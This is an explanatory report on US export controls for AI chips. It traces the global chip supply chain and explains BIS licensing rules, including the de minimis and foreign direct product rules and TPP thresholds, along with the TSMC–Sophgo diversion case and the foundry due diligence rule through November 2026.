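# Export controls on AI chips and the global supply chain: enforcement, offshoring and the search for other suppliers

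## How is an AI chip made, and in which countries?

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit the computing power that China can get from AI chips, the processors built to train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commercial goods, software and technology that also have military uses.

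AI chips are hard for one country to control. An American company typically designs the chip, a Taiwanese factory makes it with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and the memory beside it comes from South Korea. The finished product can reach its buyer without passing through the United States.

### From design file to server

This section follows Nvidia's H200 because it is the most powerful Nvidia AI chip that the United States licenses for sale to China. Nvidia, based in California, designs chips but owns no chip factory and pays others to manufacture them. Its engineers describe what the circuit should do in a specialised programming language. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns that description into billions of transistors, lays them out with their wiring, and checks the result for errors before production. This software has three major sellers, according to the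 Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, a background report for Congress. Synopsys and Cadence are American, and Siemens EDA has a German owner.

Designers also license intellectual property from other firms. Nvidia sells some of its AI chips joined to a general-purpose processor called Grace. Grace uses an instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) licensed from Arm, a British firm (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*).

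The finished design is a data file, which goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the H200, the foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC turns the file into a set of photomasks, which work like stencils, and prints the pattern onto discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer of the chip, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, expose it to light through the mask, etch away what the pattern leaves unprotected, and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. Other machines inspect the wafer between steps. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times over several months.

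Nvidia's chips are among the largest made, often close to the biggest area a lithography machine can expose at once, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. Designers therefore include spare parts, such as extra processing cores, so that the manufacturer can switch off faulty ones and still sell the chip. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the silicon used for the H200's generation has 18,432 cores of one common type, while the products on sale have either 16,896 or 14,592 working cores. In 2024, Nvidia began joining two pieces of silicon into one processor in its Blackwell generation.

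A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster by stacking memory chips and connecting the stack to the processor through a very wide interface. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. Memory has become a tighter limit over time because it has improved more slowly than processing speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic doubled about every 1.4 years, while the size and bandwidth of their memory took more than three years to double.

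A packaging plant mounts the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, seals them into a single unit and tests it. TSMC does much of this work in Taiwan, and specialist contractors elsewhere in Asia also do some. Server makers, including Foxconn of Taiwan and Supermicro of the United States, then combine the packaged chips with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The Congressional Research Service reports that Lenovo, another server maker, is an authorised Nvidia partner although it is under Chinese control.

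### The machines and materials behind the factory

TSMC buys its chipmaking tools from other companies. The most specialised is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells it. ASML relies on two German suppliers, Trumpf and Zeiss. Trumpf's laser strikes droplets of molten tin, which emit EUV light, and Zeiss's mirrors direct that light onto the wafer.

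The older technique, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, shines light of a longer wavelength through a film of water. Factories without EUV machines, which only ASML makes, can still use DUV to produce fairly advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and causes more defects. China has no EUV machines in production but has several hundred DUV machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, concludes that those machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026.

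For the other steps, three American toolmakers and one Japanese firm stand out. Applied Materials is strongest in depositing films and implanting atoms, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection. Tokyo Electron leads in the machines that apply and develop photoresist, and competes in etching and deposition. Japanese firms are also leading suppliers of silicon wafers and photoresist, while China controls much of the supply of rare earths and some other minerals.

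A chokepoint is a step that very few firms, in a small number of countries, can perform. The foundry business is highly concentrated. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026).

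| Chokepoint | Main firms | Home country | Market position |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDA software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | United States; German owner for Siemens EDA | Three major sellers |
| Fabrication by foundries | TSMC; Samsung; SMIC | Taiwan; South Korea; China | 72.5%; 5.9%; 5.4% (second quarter of 2026) |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea; United States for Micron | Three main producers |
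| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | Sole supplier |
| Deposition, etching, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan for Tokyo Electron | A few leading firms for each type of machine |

The foundry percentages understate TSMC's dominance in the most advanced work because they measure revenue from chips of every kind, including cheap ones for cars and appliances. Production of AI chips is even more concentrated. A small number of factories produce virtually all the high-end ones, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on whether governments could restrain AI development.

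### Why the work spread across so many countries

Until the 1980s, most chip companies designed, manufactured and sold their own products. *Export Controls and US-China Technology Competition in an Interdependent World* (Branstetter, 2024) traces how that changed. American firms were losing ground to Japanese manufacturers, and the US government responded with trade restrictions and some support for domestic production, but fabrication kept moving to Asia. Meanwhile, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, pioneered the foundry model, in which a company manufactures chips that other companies design. TSMC promised never to sell chips under its own brand, so designers could share their plans with it without helping a competitor.

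Dividing the work between chip designers and foundries suited both sides because a leading factory costs well over ten billion dollars and pays for itself only if it stays busy. A foundry can keep one busy with orders from many customers, but most designers could never do so with their own products alone. Nearly tariff-free trade in electronics and stronger international protection for intellectual property made it safer and cheaper to split the work across borders.

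Offshoring, the movement of production out of a firm's home country, also saved money, which American firms put into new products and research, according to Branstetter. By 2021 American chip companies had a larger share of world chip revenue than those of any other country, although only a small fraction of fabrication took place in the United States. In April 2024 they accounted for nearly two-thirds of the stock-market value of the hundred largest listed chip firms, in large part because of investors' enthusiasm for a few chip designers.

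It is hard to say how much of this success came from offshoring. Over the same decades, the best opportunities shifted from hardware to software, and American companies hired many engineers from abroad. Branstetter credits both changes with helping the United States overtake Japan, so the savings from offshoring were one cause among several. In the resulting division of labour, American firms sell design software and machines that foreign factories would struggle to replace, while the United States depends on Taiwan for the most advanced manufacturing.

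### The vocabulary of licensing

The EAR, published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, define an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export. A reexport is the shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another, for example from Malaysia to China. If goods pass through a third country on the way, the rules for their final destination still apply.

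A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules would otherwise forbid. In practice, the officials' starting position matters. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse, and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve. BIS made clear in October 2023 that officials may still approve individual applications under this policy, so it is not a ban. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts, without presuming an outcome.

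These distinctions can determine the route a chip travels. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of the H200 and similar chips from the United States to customers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments to China from any other country stayed under the presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan and bound for China therefore has to go first to the United States, where an independent laboratory tests samples from the batch. This route also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when the chips enter the country.

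To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × bit length

MAC_TOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula multiplies this by 2 because each step contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being processed. TPP is therefore trillions of operations per second times bit length. The H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. At 8 bits it runs twice as fast, so the result is the same. BIS multiplies by bit length because a designer could otherwise double a chip's apparent power by quoting its speed on shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

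The main threshold for control is a TPP of 4,800, and the January 2026 policy covers chips below 21,000. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's B300, which the company is not allowed to sell to China, has 3.54 times the TPP of the H200 and 23.6 times that of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. TPP is a flawed measure of usefulness because it ignores how quickly memory can feed the processor, so the January 2026 policy also limits memory bandwidth.

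### The aims of the controls

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. It was concerned that supercomputers help to design nuclear and other advanced weapons, and that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve those designs further. The agency also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or interfere unduly with trade.

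In practice the aims are wider. The Congressional Research Service describes an effort to preserve the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's attempt to build a self-sufficient chip industry. Branstetter contrasts the controls with ordinary sanctions, which a government imposes to change another's behaviour and lifts once it changes. The chip controls are meant to hold back a capability, so no concession would obviously end them.

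The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited "leadership" as a goal both when it restricted sales in 2022 and when it opened the way for the H200 in January 2026. Its most recent rule extends the controls from the chips themselves to their use over a network. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the rule's purpose as preventing buyers from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

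### Timeline

- **2019:** The Netherlands declines to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China.
- **2019:** BIS puts the Chinese technology company Huawei on its Entity List, so that suppliers need a licence to send it controlled items.
- **May 2020:** BIS extends its rules to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment.
- **October 2022:** BIS restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China as a whole.
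- **October 2023:** BIS tightens the limits to cover chips that Nvidia had modified for China.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds HBM and further chipmaking tools.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the next administration decides not to enforce.
- **January 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for exports of H200-class chips to China.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access to AI chips, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

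## How can one country control chips and machines made in another?

The United States has no general authority over a sale between a Taiwanese factory and a Malaysian buyer. To require a licence for it, BIS needs some link to the United States. The link may be the item's origin, its contents, the technology used to produce it, or an American person who helps with the sale.

Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, such a link makes an item "subject to the EAR", giving BIS authority over it. The seller needs a licence only if another part of the rules requires one for that item, destination, buyer or use. Many ordinary American goods are subject to the EAR but go abroad without a licence.

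### American origin

An American-made item stays subject to the EAR wherever it is and however many owners it has had. If a distributor in Malaysia resells an American etching machine to a Chinese factory, the resale is a reexport under US rules. Foreign goods passing through the United States are also subject to the rules while they are there. BIS's authority does not depend on what the seller knows in either case.

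Control over software can last for years after the first sale, because customers often have to renew their access. In December 2024 BIS made clear that a software key is subject to the same export controls as the program or machine it unlocks. If a foreign chip designer is added to the Entity List, its American supplier may need a licence to send the next key, even if the original sale needed none. The EAR does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research intended for publication.

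### The de minimis rule

Many foreign products contain American parts. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made item becomes subject to the EAR when its controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value. The threshold is 25% for most destinations, including China, and 10% for a few countries under much broader US restrictions, such as Iran. The seller works out the share with a formula from BIS:

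American share = (value of controlled American content ÷ value of the foreign-made item) × 100

Both values must be fair market values, and the seller has to keep a record of its method. If the result is exactly 25%, the item stays outside the rules.

The formula counts only "controlled" content. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, an American part generally counts if it would need a licence or a licence exception to go to the finished product's final destination. A part might therefore count in a machine bound for China but not in an identical machine bound for Germany, so a seller has to know the destination before it can calculate the percentage.

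BIS has set the threshold at zero for some products. In October 2023 it did so for certain lithography machines that Chinese factories could use to make advanced chips, unless the exporting country already controlled them. *Slaying Self-Reliance*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, describes this as a way to make the Netherlands tighten its own controls on DUV machines. Japan had added such equipment to its control list in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed in September 2024.

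### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule covers foreign products that depend on American technology, even if they contain no American parts. A chip may qualify because its maker directly used specified American technology or software. It may also qualify because the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory, is a product of American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, even if it was built outside the United States.

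The rule applies to chips from foundries such as TSMC if just one machine essential to making them is derived from the specified American technology, even if the finished chips contain nothing American and never enter the United States.

The rule has several versions, each with its own list of technologies, products and destinations or buyers. Most apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the relevant destination, buyer or use. In the EAR, knowledge includes having reason to know, so a seller cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. BIS publishes a list of these "red flags" and expects sellers to resolve them before going ahead. A seller can ask its supplier to certify that an item would fall under the rule, but BIS does not consider a certificate a sufficient check. BIS can also notify a company directly that a foreign-made item is covered.

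### The buyer, the use and the people involved

An ordinary Entity List entry requires suppliers to get a licence for items already subject to the EAR, but it does not by itself give BIS authority over foreign goods. A Korean company could still send a listed Chinese firm a product with no relevant American link. To close that gap, BIS marks some entries with a footnote that applies a special version of the foreign direct product rule. The seller then needs a licence if it knows that the marked company is a party to the sale, even as an intermediary, or that the item will go into something the company makes or orders.

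In September 2025 BIS complicated this check by extending these rules to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) then suspended that change until 9 November 2026.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer will do with an item. A component that normally needs no licence may need one if the seller knows that it will help to produce advanced chips in China, but the item must still be subject to the EAR through its origin, its content or the way it was made. BIS also controls parts for Chinese companies that develop chipmaking tools, and this control can still apply to an American part after a foreign supplier has built it into something else. In November 2026 BIS added an end-use control on data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

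Sellers can find it difficult to know what happens inside a factory. A Chinese company might make older chips in one building and advanced ones next door. If the buildings are connected so that production can run across both, BIS treats them as a single facility unless the exporter can show that no advanced production happens in the building it supplies.

The US-persons rule applies to people and companies, so it can cover work on items that have no American link. US persons include American citizens, permanent residents and companies organised under American law, wherever they are. *The United States Announces Export Controls*, a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains that since October 2022 they have needed a licence for specified activities they know will support the development or production of certain chips in China. An American company may therefore need a licence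 to service a foreign machine in a Chinese factory.

BIS has no matching "foreign persons" rule, so it cannot require a licence from a Dutch engineer merely because he works in a Chinese chip factory. According to Rhodium Group, BIS uses the de minimis and foreign direct product rules to achieve a similar effect by controlling the machines and parts that foreign companies supply.

### How the foreign direct product rule grew

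An older version of the rule covered sensitive foreign products made with sensitive American technology. In May 2020 BIS targeted a single company, Huawei, by extending the rule to chips made to Huawei's own designs. In August it added other items that Huawei would buy or use. TSMC could no longer make Huawei's chips without a licence because its factories relied heavily on American equipment, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. Even a simple chip can fall under the Huawei rule if its production used the specified technology.

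BIS soon applied the same method to whole countries. In February 2022 it announced versions of the rule for Russia and Belarus less than 24 hours after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

In October 2022 BIS introduced two versions of the foreign direct product rule aimed at China's computing power. The advanced computing rule covered AI chips and the computers that contain them. The supercomputer rule covered a much wider range of foreign-made items if the seller knew they would go into a supercomputer in China or help to build, run or repair one. BIS also widened the rule for certain Chinese organisations on the Entity List, which are now marked with footnote 4.

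The advanced computing rule at first applied to items bound for China. In October 2023 BIS extended it to other countries it considered security or missile-technology risks, with exceptions for some allies, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended it to destinations worldwide. When BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept that worldwide scope, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

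The rules cover these chips worldwide, but not every sale needs a licence. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes an AI chip for a buyer in Germany. The chip is subject to the EAR from the start, whether or not anyone suspects that it will end up in China. The sale to Germany may not need a licence, but a later shipment from there to China would. In guidance of 31 May 2026, described in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS confirmed that suppliers also need a licence to sell to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company takes delivery in another country.

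BIS abandoned one extension of the rule. The Diffusion Rule had extended it to AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. This extension treated a data centre much like a factory, so weights produced abroad on controlled chips could become subject to the EAR. In November 2026 BIS removed the control category that the extension depended on.

### HBM and chipmaking tools in December 2024

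Until December 2024, Chinese companies that designed their own AI chips could still buy large amounts of HBM from South Korea. BIS then extended the advanced computing rule to HBM. The rule applied to Samsung and SK Hynix because they make their memory with American tools.

The new control is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the bandwidth of a memory stack divided by its area. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. CSIS gives a figure of 3.3, above which sales to China are effectively barred. Below 3.3, suppliers from the United States and certain allied countries can use a licence exception if they meet strict conditions, such as selling directly to the final user, who may not put the memory into AI chips. HBM2, introduced in 2016, can still go to China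 on these terms, while newer generations need a licence that BIS expects to refuse.

BIS also wrote two new versions of the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency reported that Chinese factories had kept buying foreign-made tools that depended on American technology. According to Rhodium Group, American toolmakers had also caused concern in Washington by selling through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia whose decision-makers were not US persons.

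One of the new versions covers a short list of advanced tools bound for any buyer in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a longer list of tools and parts, many of which are also useful for older chips, when the buyer is marked with footnote 5 on the Entity List. BIS initially marked sixteen organisations this way, including subsidiaries of SMIC and factories connected with Huawei. A month later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which is mainly about how foundries check their customers, amended the new rules. The footnote 5 version now also covers unlisted buyers at Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory.

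Both versions go further than the Huawei rule because they cover a foreign tool made without American equipment if the tool *contains* a chip made with such equipment. Almost every modern machine contains chips, and BIS presumes that any chip has passed through at least one qualifying American tool during fabrication, packaging or testing. A single chip is therefore a red flag that the whole machine is covered. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* calls this the "Princess and the Pea" rule.

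### Which countries received exemptions?

The December rules let companies in 33 countries, many of them allies, export the advanced tools without an American licence. The countries included Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands and most other members of the European Union. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Israel were not on the list, although all five matter to the toolmaking industry.

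A country outside the list could still gain an exemption for the advanced tools by putting the same item on its own control list and applying the same policy to licence applications. According to CSIS, none of the five had done so as of December 2024.

BIS explained that the exempt governments belonged to international export control arrangements and had the legal power to control important tools. That cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea belongs to the main arrangement too but was not exempt. Not every exempt country had matched the American controls, either. Rhodium Group notes that Germany had resisted doing so and could lose its exemption if it kept resisting. It reads the exemptions as a way to press allies into adopting their own controls.

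For the advanced tools, the exemption depends mainly on where the exporter ships from. A Dutch company can use it when shipping from the Netherlands, but not when shipping the same machine from Malaysia. Companies with Chinese parents cannot use it anywhere. The footnote 5 rule also depends on where the exporter is headquartered. A Malaysian company shipping from Malaysia to a marked buyer needs a licence for everything on the longer list. A Japanese company's plant in Malaysia needs one only for a narrower category, which includes tools that help factories make finer circuits with DUV machines.

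### One machine, several answers

Suppose a toolmaker assembles a $10 million machine outside the United States. It contains $2 million of controlled American parts, including one American chip. The American share is:

($2 million ÷ $10 million) × 100 = 20%

For a sale to China, the machine passes the ordinary 25% test, so it is not subject to the EAR unless a special rule applies. It would fail the test for Iran, where the threshold is 10%. Any American spare parts that the toolmaker later ships to China separately are still subject to the EAR because of their origin.

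The 25% threshold drops to zero if the machine is on the list of advanced tools, contains an American chip of a controlled type and ships from Malaysia to China. The toolmaker might respond by replacing all $2 million of American parts with Japanese ones. Even then, the foreign direct product rule would still apply if the machine contained a chip made in Taiwan or Japan with qualifying American equipment.

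The table shows how the answer depends on the machine, the buyer and the country of assembly. It covers a toolmaker headquartered where it assembles and ships the machine, under the December 2024 exemptions.

| Machine | Assembled in | Buyer | American licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the longer list | Malaysia | Unlisted Chinese factory making only older chips | No | 20% is below the 25% threshold |
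| On the longer list | Malaysia | SMIC subsidiary with a footnote 5 mark | Yes | Zero threshold and footnote 5 rule |
| Advanced | Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea or Taiwan | Unlisted factory in China | Yes | Zero threshold and advanced-tools rule; no exemption |
| Advanced | Japan or the Netherlands | Unlisted factory in China | No | Country exemption; the home government's controls apply |
| Advanced, with all American parts replaced | Malaysia | Unlisted factory in China | Yes | A chip inside the machine was made with American equipment |

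Under the US-persons rule, an American company could need a licence to install even the machine in the first row if it knew that the factory was in fact making advanced chips. The toolmaker would also have to reconsider whether it needed a licence itself, because the footnote 5 rule now covers unlisted factories that make such chips.

### The charge of overreach

Governments normally regulate what happens on their territory and what their own citizens and companies do. When a Korean company sells a Korean machine to a Chinese factory, the sale takes place outside the United States and involves no American party. Critics therefore call the American rules extraterritorial, and ArentFox Schiff describe the December 2024 versions as a controversial use of the agency's authority. The critics' best example is the one-chip test, under which a chip worth a few dollars can put a $10 million machine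 under American licensing, even if the companies that built and bought it have never dealt with an American supplier. CSIS point out that the test could in theory cover every chipmaking tool in the world, even one that a Chinese company built entirely with Chinese-made chips.

The American legal argument starts with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs the executive branch to control items that could add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of American security. BIS interprets the act's purpose as including control of products made with American technology, software and goods. On this view, the agency is setting conditions on the use of American technology, and those conditions still apply to what foreign companies make with it. BIS also argues that American-made chipmaking tools are already restricted, so the same restrictions should apply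 to foreign tools that could not exist without American technology. Otherwise, foreign suppliers could take over the sales that American companies had to give up. The agency adds that it has limited the rules to particular products and buyers and has exempted many allies.

This argument is fairly strong under American law, but it does not settle whether other countries have to accept the claim. The act refers to items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and the critics dispute how far that jurisdiction extends abroad. The argument is also more convincing for some products than others. An AI chip from a foundry full of American machines depends on American technology at many steps, whereas a machine with one ordinary control chip may have only a remote connection to it.

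Foreign companies have practical reasons to comply, whatever they think of the law. BIS can issue a denial order that cuts a foreign company off from goods subject to the EAR, which few chip companies could do without. The threat is weaker inside China, and CSIS reports that Washington does not expect Chinese companies there to obey the one-chip test. Its main targets are American companies and those based in allied countries. Companies in allied countries must follow both American rules and their own country's laws. A Korean toolmaker may need licences from both Seoul and Washington for the same machine, and either government can refuse.

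## How do chipmakers and software sellers find out who their customer is?

Many American licensing rules depend on facts about the buyer, such as where its parent company is based and what it will do with the product. A foundry normally learns little of this. The customer sends a contract and a design file that describes the shapes to print on each layer of the chip. The foundry's engineers can measure the chip from this file and may recognise blocks of memory or rows of identical arithmetic units. The file does not show how fast the customer will run the chip, how many chips will share a package, or who will own the finished product.

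The foundry knows even less about who owns the chips after fabrication. It may send bare dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, to a packaging company the customer has chosen. A server maker then buys the packaged chips, and a data centre buys the servers. The foundry usually has no contract with these later owners. A company that BIS has barred can therefore ask an unlisted firm to place the order, and the foundry will see only that firm's name, address and design.

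### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September 2020, after BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei. Four years later, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, regarded as the most advanced AI chip that any Chinese company was mass-producing, and found a TSMC die inside. The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, according to a Reuters article carried by Claims Journal (2025).

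Lennart Heim, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies of this design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. His figure does not come from TSMC's records. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei. TSMC said it was committed to complying with the law and was cooperating with the Commerce Department.

TSMC could have refused the order without knowing of any link to Huawei. Since October 2022 a foundry that uses American equipment has needed a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. Heim argued that TSMC failed to identify both the real customer and the chip. The design was for AI, he said, so TSMC should not have made it for a company headquartered in China, especially given the risk that the chips would pass to a firm like Huawei.

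A laboratory made the discovery by buying a finished product and opening it. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China any chips of the 7-nanometre generation or finer that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transactions. In April 2025 two people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more, which implies sales of at least $500 million. No fine that large had followed by February 2026, when BIS (2026) announced a settlement of about $252 million with the toolmaker Applied Materials and described it as the second-highest penalty in its history. Seagate, an American maker of hard disks, had agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei. No settlement with TSMC has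 come to light since February 2026.

### The presumption that a chip is for AI

BIS responded to the Sophgo case on 16 January 2025, in its last days under President Biden, by publishing what the industry calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Until then, a foundry could rely on the customer's description of a chip and apply for a licence if the stated performance crossed the threshold. Under the new rule, the foundry must start by assuming that the chip is controlled.

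According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a foundry or packaging company that wants to ship certain logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) must presume that each chip belongs in BIS's category for the most powerful AI chips and that its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. The presumption covers logic chips of the "16/14 nanometre node" or finer. Node names refer to generations of manufacturing, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. The presumption also covers any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat on it.

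Many harmless chips meet this description. The 16 and 14 nanometre generations are about a decade old, and designers use them for phones, televisions and cars. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the presumption originally brought a licence requirement for every country. To spare the many low-risk sales, BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

**The designer has approval.** BIS keeps a list of approved designers, and a foundry can make their chips without treating each chip as a suspected AI processor. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* reproduces the June 2025 list, which includes Nvidia, AMD, Apple and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, as well as companies better known for other products, such as Boeing and the payments firm Block.

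A designer without full approval may still hold temporary "authorised" status. Designers from Taiwan and many allied countries have this status without applying until a cut-off date, which BIS first set at 13 April 2026. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), published that month, moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. After the cut-off, a designer must have applied for full approval to hold the status, which then lasts 180 days.

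**The foundry counts the transistors.** A foundry that packages the chip itself can overcome the presumption by confirming that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For comparison, the die in Nvidia's H200 has about 80 billion. The foundry can work out the number without trusting the customer, because it knows how densely its own process packs transistors and can measure the die:

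Approximate transistor count = transistors per square millimetre × die area

If the process fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre, a die of 600 square millimetres has about 54 billion transistors and fails the test, while one of 200 square millimetres has about 18 billion and passes.

**An approved packaging company counts the transistors.** The count applies to the final package because a designer could otherwise order dies of 200 square millimetres and later join two of them into a processor with 36 billion transistors. If an outside company does the packaging, BIS must have approved that company. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that there are 24 approved packaging companies worldwide, six of them Korean.

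The number of transistors is only a rough guide to what a chip can do. A large processor for network equipment might exceed the limit of 30 billion and have little use in AI, while a designer could build fairly capable AI chips below the limit and connect many of them over a network. BIS accepted this imprecision because a foundry can check the number on its own premises.

### A rule with uncertain force

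For most of the foundry rule's first two years, nobody outside BIS could be sure how far it applied. A foundry has to overcome the presumption only if a controlled chip would need a licence for that destination or buyer. The AI Diffusion Rule, published one day before the foundry rule, had created a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it left the foundry rule in force but gave foundries much less reason to obey it. Alper reported for Reuters that the announcement created doubt about whether BIS would enforce the foundry rule either.

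The doubt mattered most for designers outside China. If a controlled chip could go to Malaysia without a licence, a foundry might conclude that it didn't need to check a Malaysian designer. In June 2026 Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, warned that front companies for Chinese firms could use this gap to order custom chips from TSMC. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, then asked BIS to address the problem, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). BIS had just confirmed that sales of finished chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, but the senators wanted it to deal directly with foundry orders.

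Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that a manufacturer supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would be breaking American rules. According to a July 2026 letter to him, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the gap was still open. Kessler's answer was legally sound but did little for enforcement, because a front company hides the fact that makes the sale illegal. The foundry rule was supposed to make foundries check who their customers were.

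In August John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China, pressed the same point. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* quotes his complaint that foundries might be exporting unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the required checks. Moolenaar (2026) also asked BIS whether it had found any resulting diversion. By the summer of 2026, then, lawmakers knew about the gap but did not know how many chips had passed through it.

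### What changed in November 2026

BIS then reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption for designers in the places that worried it most. It did so in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also restricts the use of chips over a network. The change took effect on 19 November 2026, and whether it applies depends on where the designer is located and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

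The stricter treatment covers China, Russia and other countries that BIS considers security or missile-technology risks. It also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Counting transistors no longer helps designers with ties to these countries.

| Way to overcome the presumption | Who does the checking | Designers connected to the affected countries | Other designers |
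|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised designer | BIS | Still open | Still open |
| Fewer than 30 billion transistors, packaged by the foundry | The foundry | Closed | Still open |
| Fewer than 30 billion transistors, packaged by an approved company | The packaging company | Closed | Still open |

According to 이, BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised company in South-East Asia, splitting an AI chip into parts below the limit and having a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make them. A foundry that does not know the parts belong together cannot detect this from the transistor count. BIS now makes that judgement itself by requiring the designer to come forward.

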